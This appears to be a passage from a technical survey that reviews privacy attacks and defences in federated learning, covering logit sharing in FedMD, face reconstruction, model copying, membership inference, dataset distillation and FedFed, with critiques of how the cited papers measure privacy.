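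Li and Wang tested FedMD with ten clients, each with a different network. In one test, the public data were CIFAR-10, and each client held only 18 private images, three from each of six classes in the related CIFAR-100 collection. A network can easily memorise so few images. Li and Wang measured accuracy but ran no privacy attacks.

Later experiments also cover three schemes related to FedMD. In DS-FL, the public images have no labels and the server sharpens the averaged scores. In Cronus, clients send probabilities instead of logits, and the server uses an average that resists outliers. In FedGEMS, the server also trains a larger model of its own.

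### How private records affect scores on public images

A network's scores reflect how common each class was in its training data. In *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) trained a network on a part of CIFAR-10 in which cats and trucks were over-represented, then averaged its probabilities over 500 pictures of horses. The averages were 0.57 for "horse", 0.22 for "cat" and 0.07 for "truck", so the two over-represented classes ranked second and third, after the correct class.

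Predictions can also reveal whether a single record was in the training data. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) studied distillation, in which a "student" network learns from the scores of a "teacher", much as FedMD clients learn from the consensus. In one case, they used predictions for ten other images to infer whether a picture of a red parrot was in the teacher's training data. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others had similar red hues, and training on the parrot had made the teacher rate them as slightly more bird-like.

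Jagielski and colleagues looked for such traces by training 4,000 networks on similar data, some with the target record and some without it. They then found the images whose score for the target's class differed most between the two groups. On CIFAR-10, the attack detected 0.1% of the teacher's records while wrongly flagging 0.01% of other records. This is ten times better than chance, but still very few records. Some individual records were much easier to detect, and the average is a poor measure of their risk.

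The traces were stronger when the images the teacher scored included near-duplicates of its training records. In FedMD, this would happen if a client's private photograph also appeared in the public dataset.

### Reconstructing faces with paired logits

In *Breaching FedMD*, Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023) tried to recover faces from clients' logits. Each class in their experiments is one person. The clients hold clear photographs of 200 people, and the public data contain masked, blurred or childhood photographs of the same people along with clear photographs of others.

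The attack, called paired-logits inversion, uses the difference between a client's model, which has trained on the private photographs, and a server model that has trained only on public data. It works as follows:

1. The server trains its own model on the public data.
2. For each clear public photograph $x_i$, the server converts its own logits and client $k$'s logits into probabilities $p_i^0$ and $p_i^k$.
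3. It trains an inversion network $G$ to turn each pair back into the photograph, by minimising $\sum_i \lVert G(p_i^0, p_i^k) - x_i \rVert$.
4. To draw private person $j$, it feeds $G$ the pair of probabilities that it would expect for a private photograph of $j$.

The server never receives the scores for a private photograph, so it makes up the pair in step 4 by assuming that the client's model would be certain and its own model very unsure. With 1,000 people and the published settings, the client's probability for person $j$ is 100%, and the server's is 0.12% for $j$ and 0.10% for each other person.

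This pair does not depend on the private photographs, so everything the attack learns about them comes from the client's scores for public faces. For example, if the client's model gives bearded strangers a slightly higher score for person $j$, the inversion network can learn to draw a beard when the score for $j$ is high.

Takahashi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if its output was more similar to the average private photograph of the right person than to the average for any other person in the private data or to any public average. Random guesses would succeed at most about 0.5% of the time. The table gives the results for FedMD.

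| Dataset | Public photographs of the private people | Success with 1 client | Success with 10 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | Blurred | 94.0% | 74.5% |
| LAG | Taken in youth | 60.0% | 63.5% |
| LFW | Masked | 99.5% | 79.0% |

DS-FL was harder to attack on LAG and LFW. With ten clients, the attack success rate was about 15% on those two datasets and 62.5% on FaceScrub.

Comparing the two models adds less to the success rate than the attack's name suggests. In a separate test with ten clients, the client's scores alone gave success rates of 55.5% on FaceScrub, 57.0% on LAG and 71.5% on LFW. Adding the server's scores raised these to 70.0%, 65.5% and 76.5%.

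The public photographs also give the attacker much information about the private ones. In the main tests, the server used image-editing networks to remove masks, sharpen blurred faces or make young faces look older, and it pulled its reconstructions towards the edited pictures. The edited pictures were more similar to the private photographs than the reconstructions were, with an SSIM of 0.923 versus 0.476 on LFW, 0.860 versus 0.560 on FaceScrub and 0.483 versus 0.357 on LAG. An attacker who already has such public photographs may therefore learn little more about a face from the logits.

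But image similarity (SSIM) is a poor measure of whether an attack has recovered the right person, because all aligned faces look somewhat alike. When Takahashi and colleagues changed a setting that gives more weight to a model's lower scores, the attack's success rate on FaceScrub rose from 38.5% to 87.5% while SSIM fell from 0.898 to 0.449. The success rates of 65.5% to 76.5% above came from a test without edited pictures, so the clients' scores do contain information about individual people.

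Some of that information may come from the public photographs, since clients train on those too. In one example from LAG, the image recovered from the client that held the person's private photographs stood out from those recovered from the nine other clients. This suggests that the private photographs affected the recovered image, and the server could use the difference to identify which client holds data on that person.

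Takahashi and colleagues note that their attack produces a representative image of a class, not an exact copy of any photograph. Such an image would reveal very little for a class such as "truck", but it can be a recognisable portrait when the class is a person.

They also offer a proof that gradients contain at least as much information about an input as the model's output for that input. But FedMD clients never send outputs for private inputs, so the proof does not compare the messages clients send in the two kinds of scheme.

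### Copying a client's model

A server can also use a client's logits to train a copy of the client's model. This matters even if no record leaks, because companies may choose FedMD to keep their models secret.

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*, developed an attack called AdaMSA (adaptive model stealing attack). The server knows the public images and the client's logits in each round, but not the design of the client's network or what its data look like. It trains the copy to match a weighted average of the client's recent logits,

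$$\hat p^{\,T} = \sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T} \frac{t}{Z}\, p^t, \qquad Z = \sum_{t=T-T_0}^{T} t,$$

where $p^t$ are the logits from round $t$, $T$ is the current round and $T_0$ is the number of earlier rounds to include. In round 10 with $T_0 = 3$, the logits from rounds 7 to 10 get weights of 0.21, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.29. Later rounds count for more because the model has had more training by then.

Wan and colleagues measured the accuracy of both the client's model and the copy on new images of the same kind as the client's private data. They used the digits from EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

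| Private images | Public images | Client's model | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | EMNIST | 83.43% | 83.79% |
| SVHN | SVHN | 71.11% | 71.25% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 53.57% | 53.78% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 51.14% | 53.54% |

The copy was as accurate as the original in every case, even when the public images showed animals and vehicles instead of digits. Using earlier rounds helped a little. With SVHN as both public and private data, accuracy rose from 68.99% when the server used only the current round to 71.25% with three earlier ones. The design of the client's network hardly mattered. When the client used the eight-layer network AlexNet, its model reached 75.10% accuracy and the copy 75.33%.

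Two models with equal accuracy can give different answers. If one is right on 53.57% of images and the other on 53.78%, they could both be right on as few as 7% of them. A copy trained on the client's logits surely agrees with the client's model far more often than that, but the accuracy figures do not show how often.

They also don't show how much the copy depends on this client's private data. After the first round, each client has also learned from the consensus, which depends on all ten clients' data. The server computes the consensus, so it could train a model on it without targeting any one client. But Wan and colleagues compared AdaMSA only with other ways of copying the client's own logits.

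#### From a copied model to a private record

Wan and colleagues argue that a stolen copy of a model could help an attacker infer membership or reconstruct data from gradients, but their experiments measure only the copy's accuracy. Gradient inversion also requires a gradient computed on private data, which FedMD clients do not send and the copy cannot supply.

An attack through membership inference is more plausible. Jagielski and colleagues attacked student networks that had never seen the teacher's training data. The attack was less successful on average than a direct attack on the teacher, but for many records it worked almost as well. It also worked better than their attack on the teacher's scores alone, even though the students had learned only from those scores. Training a copy can make information about private records easier to extract, although it cannot add any. However, these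 attackers could train many comparison networks on similar data, whereas whoever runs an AdaMSA server does not know what the private data look like.

#### What the theorem bounds

Wan and colleagues also present a theorem as a bound on the privacy risk. It concerns a public dataset in which a share $\alpha$ of the images come from the same distribution as the private data and the rest come from elsewhere. For any model $h$, it states that

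$$|\epsilon_{\text{mix}}(h) - \epsilon_{\text{priv}}(h)| \le (1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda\right),$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{mix}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{priv}}$ are the model's error rates on the mixed public data and on the private data. The distance $d$ measures how different the two sources of images are, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single model can achieve on both.

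If $\alpha = 0.5$, $d = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the two error rates differ by at most 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.35. When $\alpha = 1$, the bound is zero because both datasets contain the same kind of images.

The theorem limits how much one model's error can differ between two datasets. It does not limit what the server learns about a person, and neither the clients' logits nor any individual record appears in it. It would also hold for a model that guesses at random, or one that the server trained without any message from clients. It is also hard to apply to unrelated public data, since $\lambda$ requires a correct label for every image, and a photograph of a frog has no correct label when the labels are digits.

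#### The cost of FedLP

Wan and colleagues propose a defence called FedLP (federated logit perturbation). In each round, the client draws one random number and adds it to its logit for one class on every public image, choosing the class where this would most disturb the training of a copy. Their theory shows that, for small amounts of noise, this disturbs that training at least as much as spreading the same amount over all classes.

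With SVHN as the private data, FedLP reduced the copy's accuracy to about 61%, but the accuracy of the client's own model fell by about 12 percentage points, from 71.11% to about 59%. The copy was therefore still at least as accurate as the model it copied. Wan and colleagues call the copy's accuracy "privacy loss", so any change that makes the client's model worse appears to improve privacy.

The noise may also be easy to remove. The client shifts the same class by the same amount for every image, so a server could look for a class whose average logit jumps between rounds and subtract the jump. AdaMSA does not try this.

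### Inferring label proportions

Shi and colleagues used the bias in a client's scores to estimate how much of its data belongs to each class. The server selects a set $S$ of public images with equal numbers from each class and averages the client's probabilities over them:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \text{softmax}(f_k(x)).$$

Softmax is the usual function for converting logits into probabilities. The attack depends on the model being imperfect. A model that classified every image correctly with full confidence would give an average of 10% for each of ten classes, whatever data the client held. In these experiments, the FedMD models trained on CIFAR-10 classified 61% to 77% of images correctly.

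When classes were nearly even on CIFAR-10, the attack's estimate of class proportions was off by about 1 percentage point per class, only slightly better than the error of roughly 2 points from assuming equal proportions. When a few classes dominated each client's data, the estimate was off by 3 to 4 points, compared with roughly 14 from assuming equal proportions. Shi and colleagues instead compared their attack with random proportions, which made it look better than it was in the nearly even case.

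### Inferring membership

*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a common approach to membership inference that uses shadow models. The attacker trains these models on data similar to the target's and observes how their outputs differ between records they trained on and other records. In FedMD, neither the server nor another client can easily obtain such data if the clients' datasets differ.

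Shi and colleagues compare several earlier attacks. In FD-Leaks, a malicious client uses its own model as the shadow model. The attack inferred membership correctly up to 75% of the time on CIFAR-100, counting members and non-members equally. The attacker in MIA-FedDL is also a client. That attack was right 67.0% of the time but needed extra data for its shadow models.

Wang, Wu and Guan (2024) introduced GradDiff, an attack that either a client or the server can run. It passively compares gradients, while an active version alters the target model to reveal more. Shi and colleagues cite an accuracy of 67.06% against FedGen and 79.07% against FedDistill. FedGen clients also send weights, so its result is weak evidence about what scores on public images reveal.

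Overall accuracy can hide how reliable an attack is when it labels a record as a member. Shi and colleagues therefore report the share of members that an attack finds while wrongly flagging only 1% or 0.1% of non-members.

#### Placing the target record in the public dataset

In the attacks by Shi and colleagues, the server inserts the record it wants to test into the public dataset, and the client returns scores for that exact record. This is far more direct than looking for traces of the record in scores for other images. Shi and colleagues call the server "honest-but-curious" because the schemes let it choose the public data. If the clients had agreed on a fixed public dataset beforehand, inserting a record would break the protocol.

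The server then uses a version of LiRA to compare the client's score for the record with the scores of reference models that did not train on it. Before comparing the scores, the server rescales the probability $p$ of the correct class to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose the reference models' rescaled scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1.2, and the client's model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99. The client's rescaled score is 4.6, three standard deviations above the average, so the client probably trained on the record.

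One of the attack's two versions uses the other clients' models as reference models, which works if the clients' data are similar. For FedMD on CIFAR-10, this version found 22.15% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members.

The other version trains 32 copies of the client's model on the scores that model gives to public images, leaving out the target record. The copies' scores are similar to the original's for records the original did not train on, but often differ for its training records. A copy can therefore match the model's general ability while missing part of what it memorised. The attack uses the difference in scores to identify members, and the table gives the share it found in the first round.

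| Private data | Public data | FedMD, 1% of non-members flagged | FedMD, 0.1% flagged | DS-FL, 1% flagged | DS-FL, 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classes nearly even | CIFAR-10 | 20.94% | 10.42% | 35.76% | 19.42% |
| CIFAR-10, classes nearly even | CIFAR-100 | 11.20% | 1.48% | 34.61% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, classes very uneven | CIFAR-10 | 9.74% | 2.09% | 12.89% | 3.74% |
| Fashion-MNIST, classes nearly even | Fashion-MNIST | 3.07% | 0.91% | 1.85% | 0.35% |

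Attacks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, did only slightly better than chance. Before collaboration, clients' own models reached 79% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 55% on CIFAR-10. Models that do well on new images usually memorise less of their training data.

The attack's usefulness also depends on how many of the candidates are members. Suppose a server tests 1,000 people, ten of whom are in a hospital's data. At the DS-FL rates in the first row, the 1% threshold would flag three or four members and about ten other people. The 0.1% threshold would flag about two members and one other person.

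The attack was more successful when clients trained longer on their private data. In DS-FL, it found 8.10% of members at the 1% threshold when clients made two passes through that data before sending scores, and 15.43% when they made six.

### Defences that clients might try

**Unrelated public data** gives some protection. In the table above, switching from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 reduced the share of members found in FedMD from 10.42% to 1.48% at the stricter threshold, but made almost no difference for DS-FL at the 1% threshold. Estimates of label proportions were still within 2 to 3 points per class. When the public images changed from SVHN to CIFAR-10, the client's model lost about 18 percentage points of accuracy, but copying worked as well as before relative to that model. Takahashi and colleagues always gave the attacker related public faces, so their results do not show what paired-logits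 inversion could recover without them.

**Sending scores only once** does not prevent membership inference, since the results above come from the first round. The version of the attack that uses copies became less successful in later rounds, while estimates of label proportions were about equally good in every round. In Wan and colleagues' tests on SVHN with a single exchange, the client's model reached 63.41% accuracy and the copy reached 62.49%.

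**Sending probabilities instead of logits** removes little information. Adding the same amount to all ten logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the conversion loses only one number out of ten. Cronus clients send probabilities, and the attack with copies still found 32.69% of members, compared with 35.76% for DS-FL. Clients could flatten the probabilities by first dividing the logits by a constant, but Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees the scaled logits can multiply them back.

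**Adding fresh noise to the logits in each round** protects less than it seems to, because AdaMSA averages over four rounds. With the weights given earlier, this halves the typical size of independent noise. In one test with SVHN as both public and private data, noise reduced the accuracy of the client's model from 71.11% to 65.22%, while the copy reached 67.64%. The section on mathematical guarantees discusses how much noise a formal guarantee for logits or votes would need.

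**Withholding scores for public images that are also in the private data** makes the direct membership attack impossible. Shi and colleagues tested two ways around this. In the first, the server trained a copy of the client's model on the remaining scores and ran the missing record through the copy. This identified 4.53% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, so a copied model can reveal membership, though much less reliably than the client's own scores. In the second, the server requested scores for noisy versions of the record and identified 4.23% of members.

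A server may not need either method if a client withholds scores only for records it trained on, because each missing score then identifies one of those records. The client would be safer if it removed those records from its training data and answered normally, although a server that inserted many target records could then force it to discard much of its data.

**Adding noise during training on private data** reduced membership inference the most, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. Shi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with DS-FL. The smallest amount of noise cut the share of members found at the 1% threshold from 15.76% to 2.86%, and average accuracy from 59.09% to 48.68%. Its privacy budget $\epsilon$ was above 10,000, which is no meaningful guarantee. With more noise, at $\epsilon = 231$, the guarantee was still very weak, but the attack found only 1.29% of members, close to the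 1% expected by chance. Accuracy was 21.34%.

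## Privacy tests of shared synthetic and filtered images

Researchers often judge a shared image's privacy by eye or by how closely it resembles the private records, but both methods can miss serious leaks. The risk also depends on whether the image is a sample from a model or a private photograph with part of its content removed.

### Where the shared images come from

In FAug, a generator trained on private data produces the images. The server sees the seeds directly, and these are real records, but the generated images that other devices receive can also leak private data. *Privacy for Free* (Dong, Zhao and Lyu, 2022) cites earlier work that easily matched faces from such generators to real training photographs of the same person. *FedFed* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists FAug among the schemes proposed without protecting what clients share or testing it against attacks.

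Dataset distillation, also called condensation, replaces a large dataset with a few artificial images that train a network almost as well. In FedDM, each client distils its own data and sends the resulting images to the server, which trains the global model on them.

FedFTG clients send only their models. The server trains a generator to find inputs that reveal what those models have learned, and uses the generated images to improve the global model. As with a copied model, the images add no information about private records beyond what the clients' models already contain, but they may make that information easier to extract.

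Clients in FedFed and FedXDS take real private images, remove part of the content, add noise to the rest and share the result. *FedXDS* (2026) is by Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, who also ran the sparse-feature experiments described earlier.

In *Virtual Homogeneity Learning* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the server generates images from noise alone, using an untrained network, before it receives anything from clients.

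### What each test can miss

Visual inspection catches obvious copies, but people overlook information that a computer can recover. For example, a photograph with its contrast reduced to 2% looks like a grey rectangle, but multiplying the contrast by 50 restores the picture if the file stores enough decimal places.

A large pixel difference does not prove privacy either, as the photographic negative showed. Mirroring a face or brightening it evenly can also produce a large difference.

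A common test for whole datasets is the distance to the closest record, or DCR:

$$\mathrm{DCR}(x, \mathcal{D}) = \min_{x' \in \mathcal{D}} d(x, x').$$

*Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) explains that a distance of zero means the generator has copied a training record. Synthetic records can also be close to real ones simply because they are realistic, so many versions of the test also use records held out from the generator's training. *ReMIA* (2026) describes a version that measures the share of training records that are closer to the synthetic data than to the held-out data. A share well above 50% indicates a leak.

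Such a count can hide a few severe leaks. Suppose a generator copies ten of 5,000 training records exactly and leaks nothing about the rest. The share rises only from 50% to about 50.1%, which looks like chance.

Distances also hide small identifying details. If a patient's number is printed on 1% of an X-ray's area, and a synthetic image differs from the X-ray by 0.3 at a typical pixel, copying the number perfectly reduces the distance only from 0.300 to 0.298. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) found that the test missed uniquely identifying values in practice because the other features dominated the distance. It also found no clear relation between a synthetic dataset's distance from the training data and its vulnerability to membership inference.

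The tests can themselves leak private data. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, built an attack that recovered 78% to 100% of the outliers in the training data. The attacker could only draw samples from one trained generator and query the privacy metrics. Each metric's result depends on the real records, so an attacker can use repeated queries to find them. Training the generator with differential privacy did not prevent the attack, because the metrics use the real data without noise. A federated client that checks every batch of images against its private records, and uploads only the batches that pass, would leak information about those records in a similar way.

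*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) recommends against using similarity metrics alone to report privacy. It argues that similarity matters most for records that an attacker could link to a person.

Membership inference measures a leak more directly, but an average over records can hide the most exposed ones, as the experiments on logits showed. *ReMIA* describes attacking the record with the largest average distance to its nearest neighbours, on the reasoning that isolated records are the most vulnerable.

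### The dispute over dataset distillation

Dong and colleagues argued that distillation protects privacy "for free", as a by-product of making training faster. They concentrated on distribution matching, which adjusts a small set $S$ of artificial images until its average features match those of the private set $T$:

$$\min_S\; \mathbb{E}_{\psi}\left\lVert \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\psi(x) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\psi(s)\right\rVert^2.$$

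Here $\psi$ is a randomly chosen network. The method also applies the same random changes, such as crops and flips, to both sets. The objective resembles matching a class prototype, but over many networks instead of one.

#### The starting images

The artificial images can start as random noise or as copies of private images, and the choice matters a great deal. Dong and colleagues worked out the result for linear networks. An image that starts as the private image $x_i$ ends as

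$$s_i = x_i + \bar{x}_T - \bar{x}_S,$$

where $\bar{x}_T$ is the average of the private data and $\bar{x}_S$ the average of the starting images. If a pixel is 120 in the private image, 100 in the first average and 104 in the second, it becomes 116. The server would receive a private photograph with a faint blur laid over it.

A distilled image that starts as noise ends as the same noise plus the average of the private images in its class. The server can recover that average by averaging the distilled images of the class, but it learns nothing else about single records. Real networks are not linear, so this describes the method's tendency rather than its exact output.

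The membership test results are consistent with this. Dong and colleagues report the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds 50%, so guessing scores 0% and a perfect attack scores 100%. On CIFAR-10, with one distilled image for every 100 private ones, the advantage was 64.2% for the private images used to initialize distillation. When distillation started from noise, the advantage was 1.06% ± 1.20%. The stronger LiRA attack also did little better than guessing.

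#### The corrected baseline

In *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) first objected to how Dong and colleagues had measured their baseline, which was training on a random 1% of the private images. Dong and colleagues reported that attacks on this baseline had an advantage of 92.8%, but they tested those attacks only on the chosen images and an equal number of others. For distillation from noise, they drew test records from the whole dataset. When Carlini and colleagues tested the baseline on records from the whole dataset too, the attack advantage was 1.6%, so distillation showed no significant improvement over the baseline.

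The corrected figure also shows that average attack accuracy can be a poor measure of privacy. Few people would call a model private if it were trained on the raw records of 1% of patients, yet attacks on it would barely beat guessing on average, because the other 99% have no influence on the model.

Carlini and colleagues then compared distillation with DP-SGD, the standard way to train a network with differential privacy. DP-SGD limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10.

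| Method | Accuracy | Privacy budget $\epsilon$ | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 59% | No guarantee | 1.06 ± 1.2% |
| DP-SGD, same network | 61% | 8 | 2.8 ± 0.8% |
| DP-SGD, same network, very little noise | 77% | Above 5,000 | 3.0 ± 1.0% |
| DP-SGD, best earlier result | 66% | 2 | Below 0.8% |

Without privacy protection, the best models exceeded 96% accuracy, so distillation involved a clear loss of accuracy. The comparison is less direct for FedDM because DP-SGD produces a protected model, whereas FedDM clients send images on which a server can train any model.

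#### A class with one record

Carlini and colleagues also tested a worst case. They cut one CIFAR-10 class down to a single image in one version of the dataset and two images in another, then distilled each version many times. An attacker using a model trained on the distilled images could tell with 100% accuracy which version the client had used. Differential privacy would have made the two versions hard to distinguish.

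In federated learning, clients with uneven data often hold only one or two records of a class. If a client has a single record of a class, every distilled image of that class has to match that record's features. The membership attacks in both papers used only a model trained on the distilled images, but a FedDM server also receives the images themselves. Dong and colleagues compared distilled images with private ones by eye, pixel distance and LPIPS, and concluded that the two were not perceptually similar, but their datasets had thousands of images per class.

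*Subgraph Federated Learning for Local Generalization* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies condensation to graphs, such as citation networks. Each client condenses its nodes into a few artificial ones per class, and the server merges those for each class, giving more weight to clients with many nodes of that class. Kim and colleagues argue that this avoids direct use of clients' data. But the server applies these weights after receiving the artificial nodes, so the weighting does not protect a client's rare classes from the server.

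#### The theory behind the claim

Dong and colleagues also derived a bound of order $|S|/|T|$ on how much removing one private record changes the trained model. The bound excludes records used as starting images and assumes that training picks a model $\theta$ at random with probability proportional to $\exp(-\sum_i \ell(\theta, x_i))$. Carlini and colleagues point out that this procedure is already differentially private when the loss has a limited range. The proof therefore assumes much of the privacy it is meant to explain, and ordinary training does not pick models this way.

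The last disagreement is over the "empirical" privacy budget of 2.30 that Dong and colleagues calculated from the success of one attack. An attack can establish a lower bound on the true budget, but not an upper bound. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, the average budget is 0.2, yet an attacker identifies the members of a group making up one tenth of the dataset with no false positives.

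Their reply does not refute one of the original findings, that distillation from noise resisted the average-case attacks Dong and colleagues tried. This is useful evidence for large classes but weak evidence for small ones.

### Synthetic medical images made from pixels or features

In *A New One-Shot Federated Learning Framework for Medical Imaging Classification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test whether clients can reduce leakage by generating features instead of images. Each of three clients passes its images through one convolution layer and a function that squeezes the values to between −1 and 1. The client then trains a generative model on the resulting features and sends the model to the server, which uses it to generate artificial features and trains a classifier on them.

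Ma and colleagues tested privacy by looking for memorised training images. They counted a training image as memorised if a generated image was within 0.1 of it in root-mean-square pixel difference. For the feature version, they first trained a decoder to turn features back into images. The table gives the distances for the three clients, in order.

| Dataset | Generated from pixels | Generated from features |
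|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour scans | 0.379, 0.381, 0.498 | 0.520, 0.513, 0.510 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.412, 0.405, 0.630 | 0.524, 0.506, 0.773 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.279, 0.253, 0.280 | 0.324, 0.256, 0.287 |

All of these distances exceed 0.1. The feature version is always farther from the originals, but for two of the three skin-lesion clients the difference is under 0.01. Some of the extra distance may come from the decoder, which would blur even perfectly memorised features. Passing real images through the convolution and the decoder would show how much distance the decoder adds.

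The test is also weak at detecting memorisation. If the single figure for each client is an average, it could mask a few near-copies. A pixel threshold would miss a memorised scan reproduced with a different brightness or a slight shift. Membership inference on the generative model would be more informative, particularly because the server receives the model and can draw any number of samples from it.

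Ma and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that generated features share less information with an original image than generated pictures do. They assume that a generated picture almost completely determines the original. But each generated picture is a random sample that corresponds to no particular original, and distances of 0.25 to 0.63 hardly suggest near-perfect reconstruction. Their feature extractor also typically keeps the number of channels unchanged. Earlier split learning experiments recovered close copies of images from early layers whose output contained at least as many numbers as the image.

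The scheme does classify well. On the chest X-rays, it reached 86.3% accuracy after one exchange, compared with 54.9% for federated averaging over 100 rounds and 86.1% for training on all the data in one place.

### How FedFed splits an image

In FedFed, each client splits every private image $x$ into two parts, $x = x_r + x_s$, then keeps $x_r$ and shares $x_s$. Yang and colleagues call $x_r$ the performance-robust features and $x_s$ the performance-sensitive features, but both have the same size and shape as the image.

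A generative network $q$ produces the part that stays, and the shared part is whatever is left over. The clients train $q$ together with a classifier $f$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(x - q(x)),\, y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x - q(x)\rVert^2 \le \rho.$$

The classifier has to name the object from the leftover alone, while the limit $\rho$ keeps the leftover faint. The network $q$ therefore learns to reproduce as much of the picture as it can without taking away what the classifier needs. The scheme runs as follows:

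1. Clients train $q$ and $f$ by federated averaging for 15 rounds.
2. Each client computes $x_s = x - q(x)$ for all its images.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with variance 0.15 to every pixel and sends the result to the server with the correct label.
4. The server sends the pooled collection to all clients, who train on it alongside their own raw images.

With ten clients and uneven classes, this raised the accuracy of federated averaging on CIFAR-10 from 79.35% to 92.34%. With 100 clients, accuracy rose from 49.72% to 84.06%. The shared collection takes up about 586 megabytes, as much data as is sent when the classifier goes back and forth for several rounds.

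#### Similarity of the two parts to the original

Yang and colleagues compared each part with the original image using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). The part that stays with the client scored 31.47 decibels, and the shared part scored 18.87. They conclude that the client keeps most of the visual information.

The first figure corresponds to a typical error of 2.7% of the brightness range. The two parts add up to the original, so this error equals the shared part, $x_s$. A typical pixel of $x_s$ therefore differs from zero by about seven grey levels out of 255.

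The second figure is harder to explain. The difference between the original and the shared part is $x_r$, which looks almost like the original. A typical CIFAR-10 pixel is about halfway up the brightness range, so by the same logic the score should be near 5 decibels. Perhaps Yang and colleagues brightened or rescaled the shared part before comparing it with the original.

Neither score is enough to determine how private the shared part is. A faint image can still be complete, as in the example of the low-contrast photograph, and training forces $x_s$ to keep whatever identifies the object. In a dataset of faces, that could well include the features that identify a person.

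### Attacks on FedFed

Yang and colleagues first let the server attack the shared data with model inversion, which uses a trained model to reconstruct its inputs. Without noise, the attack recovered recognisable private content from $x_s$ even though most of the picture had been removed, and they write that $x_s$ "still causes privacy leakage". The same attack failed when noise was added.

In a second test, a client attacked the others by training a generative network using its own private images and the pooled collection. This worked better than the server's attack, but according to Yang and colleagues it still could not recover the others' private images. The evidence for both tests consists of example pictures.

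Hoefler and colleagues later got a less favourable result by training a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to turn noisy images back into clean ones, and applying it to FedFed's shared data. It reconstructed a considerable amount of the original images, though less than it did from raw images with the same protection. They were testing a rival to their own scheme and judged the reconstructions by eye, but one successful reconstruction is stronger evidence than several failed attempts by other methods.

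#### A guessing game

Yang and colleagues also show readers a noisy shared image next to three photographs and ask which photograph it came from. People find this difficult because the noise is about 14 times as strong as the signal at each pixel.

A computer could pick out the right photograph much more easily. The attacker can pass each candidate photograph through $q$, compute what the client would have sent, and pick the closest match. Over all 3,072 values, a shared part with a typical strength of 0.027 has a length of $0.027 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.5. Noise with variance 0.15 has a standard deviation of only 0.39 along any one direction. If the candidates' shared parts are unrelated and equally strong, the attacker should pick the right photograph about 99% of the time. Noise that hides a picture from people may therefore do little to stop someone who already has the picture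 from learning whether a client holds it.

#### Membership inference

In the published membership test, which is less direct, the attacker trains a shadow model on the pooled collection and then attacks the global model. Adding noise with variance 0.15 to the shared part gave about the same protection as adding noise with variance 0.3 to whole images.

Yang and colleagues measured protection by recall, the share of members that the attack finds. Recall means little without the false alarm rate, since an attacker who labels every record a member has a recall of 100%. Their test also never compares a candidate record with the shared images, which would be the obvious way to use them.

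### What FedFed's privacy theorem establishes

Yang and colleagues support the scheme with a theorem, which states that FedFed needs less noise than sharing whole images for the same differential privacy guarantee. For whole images, they split the noise into $\sigma_s$ on the shared part and $\sigma_r$ on the other part, and derive

$$\epsilon' = O\!\left(\sqrt{R\log(1/\delta)}\left(\frac{\rho}{\sigma_s} + \frac{1-\rho}{\sigma_r}\right)\right).$$

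In this formula $R$ is the number of rounds and $\rho$ is the strength of the shared part as a fraction of the whole image. FedFed clients never send $x_r$, which the proof treats as adding infinite noise to it. The second term vanishes, leaving

$$\epsilon = O\!\left(\frac{\rho\sqrt{R\log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma_s}\right).$$

The symbol $O$ hides constants of unknown size, so the formula can't be used to calculate $\epsilon$ for a given amount of noise. It is also only an upper bound on $\epsilon$, so a scheme with a smaller bound than another is not necessarily more private.

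The infinite noise is also questionable. A client can withhold $x_r$ and still reveal much of it through $x_s$, because both parts come from the same picture. The outline of a face, for example, reveals a lot about the rest of the face. The definition of a valid split requires that the two parts share no information, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that overlap is almost unavoidable in practice. A sound guarantee for $x_s$ would also cover whatever $x_s$ reveals about $x_r$, so the proof could have omitted the second term and only limited how much $x_s$ can change.

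Data with smaller values needs less noise for the same privacy guarantee, but this is not an advantage in itself. A client could divide both the pixels and the noise by ten and keep the same guarantee, and the recipient could multiply the result by ten to get the same noisy image as before. The advantage depends on how useful the shared data remains relative to its noise. FedFed may well do better than sharing whole images by that measure, as its accuracy results suggest, but the theorem does not cover this measure.

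The published figures allow a rough estimate of the actual privacy budget. Two unrelated shared parts of the strength given above are about 2.1 apart. With noise of variance 0.15 and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, any guarantee that covers both must have an $\epsilon$ of at least about 37, which is far too large to be meaningful. However, the factor $\sqrt{R}$ makes the theorem's own bound looser than necessary, because clients send their noisy images only once.

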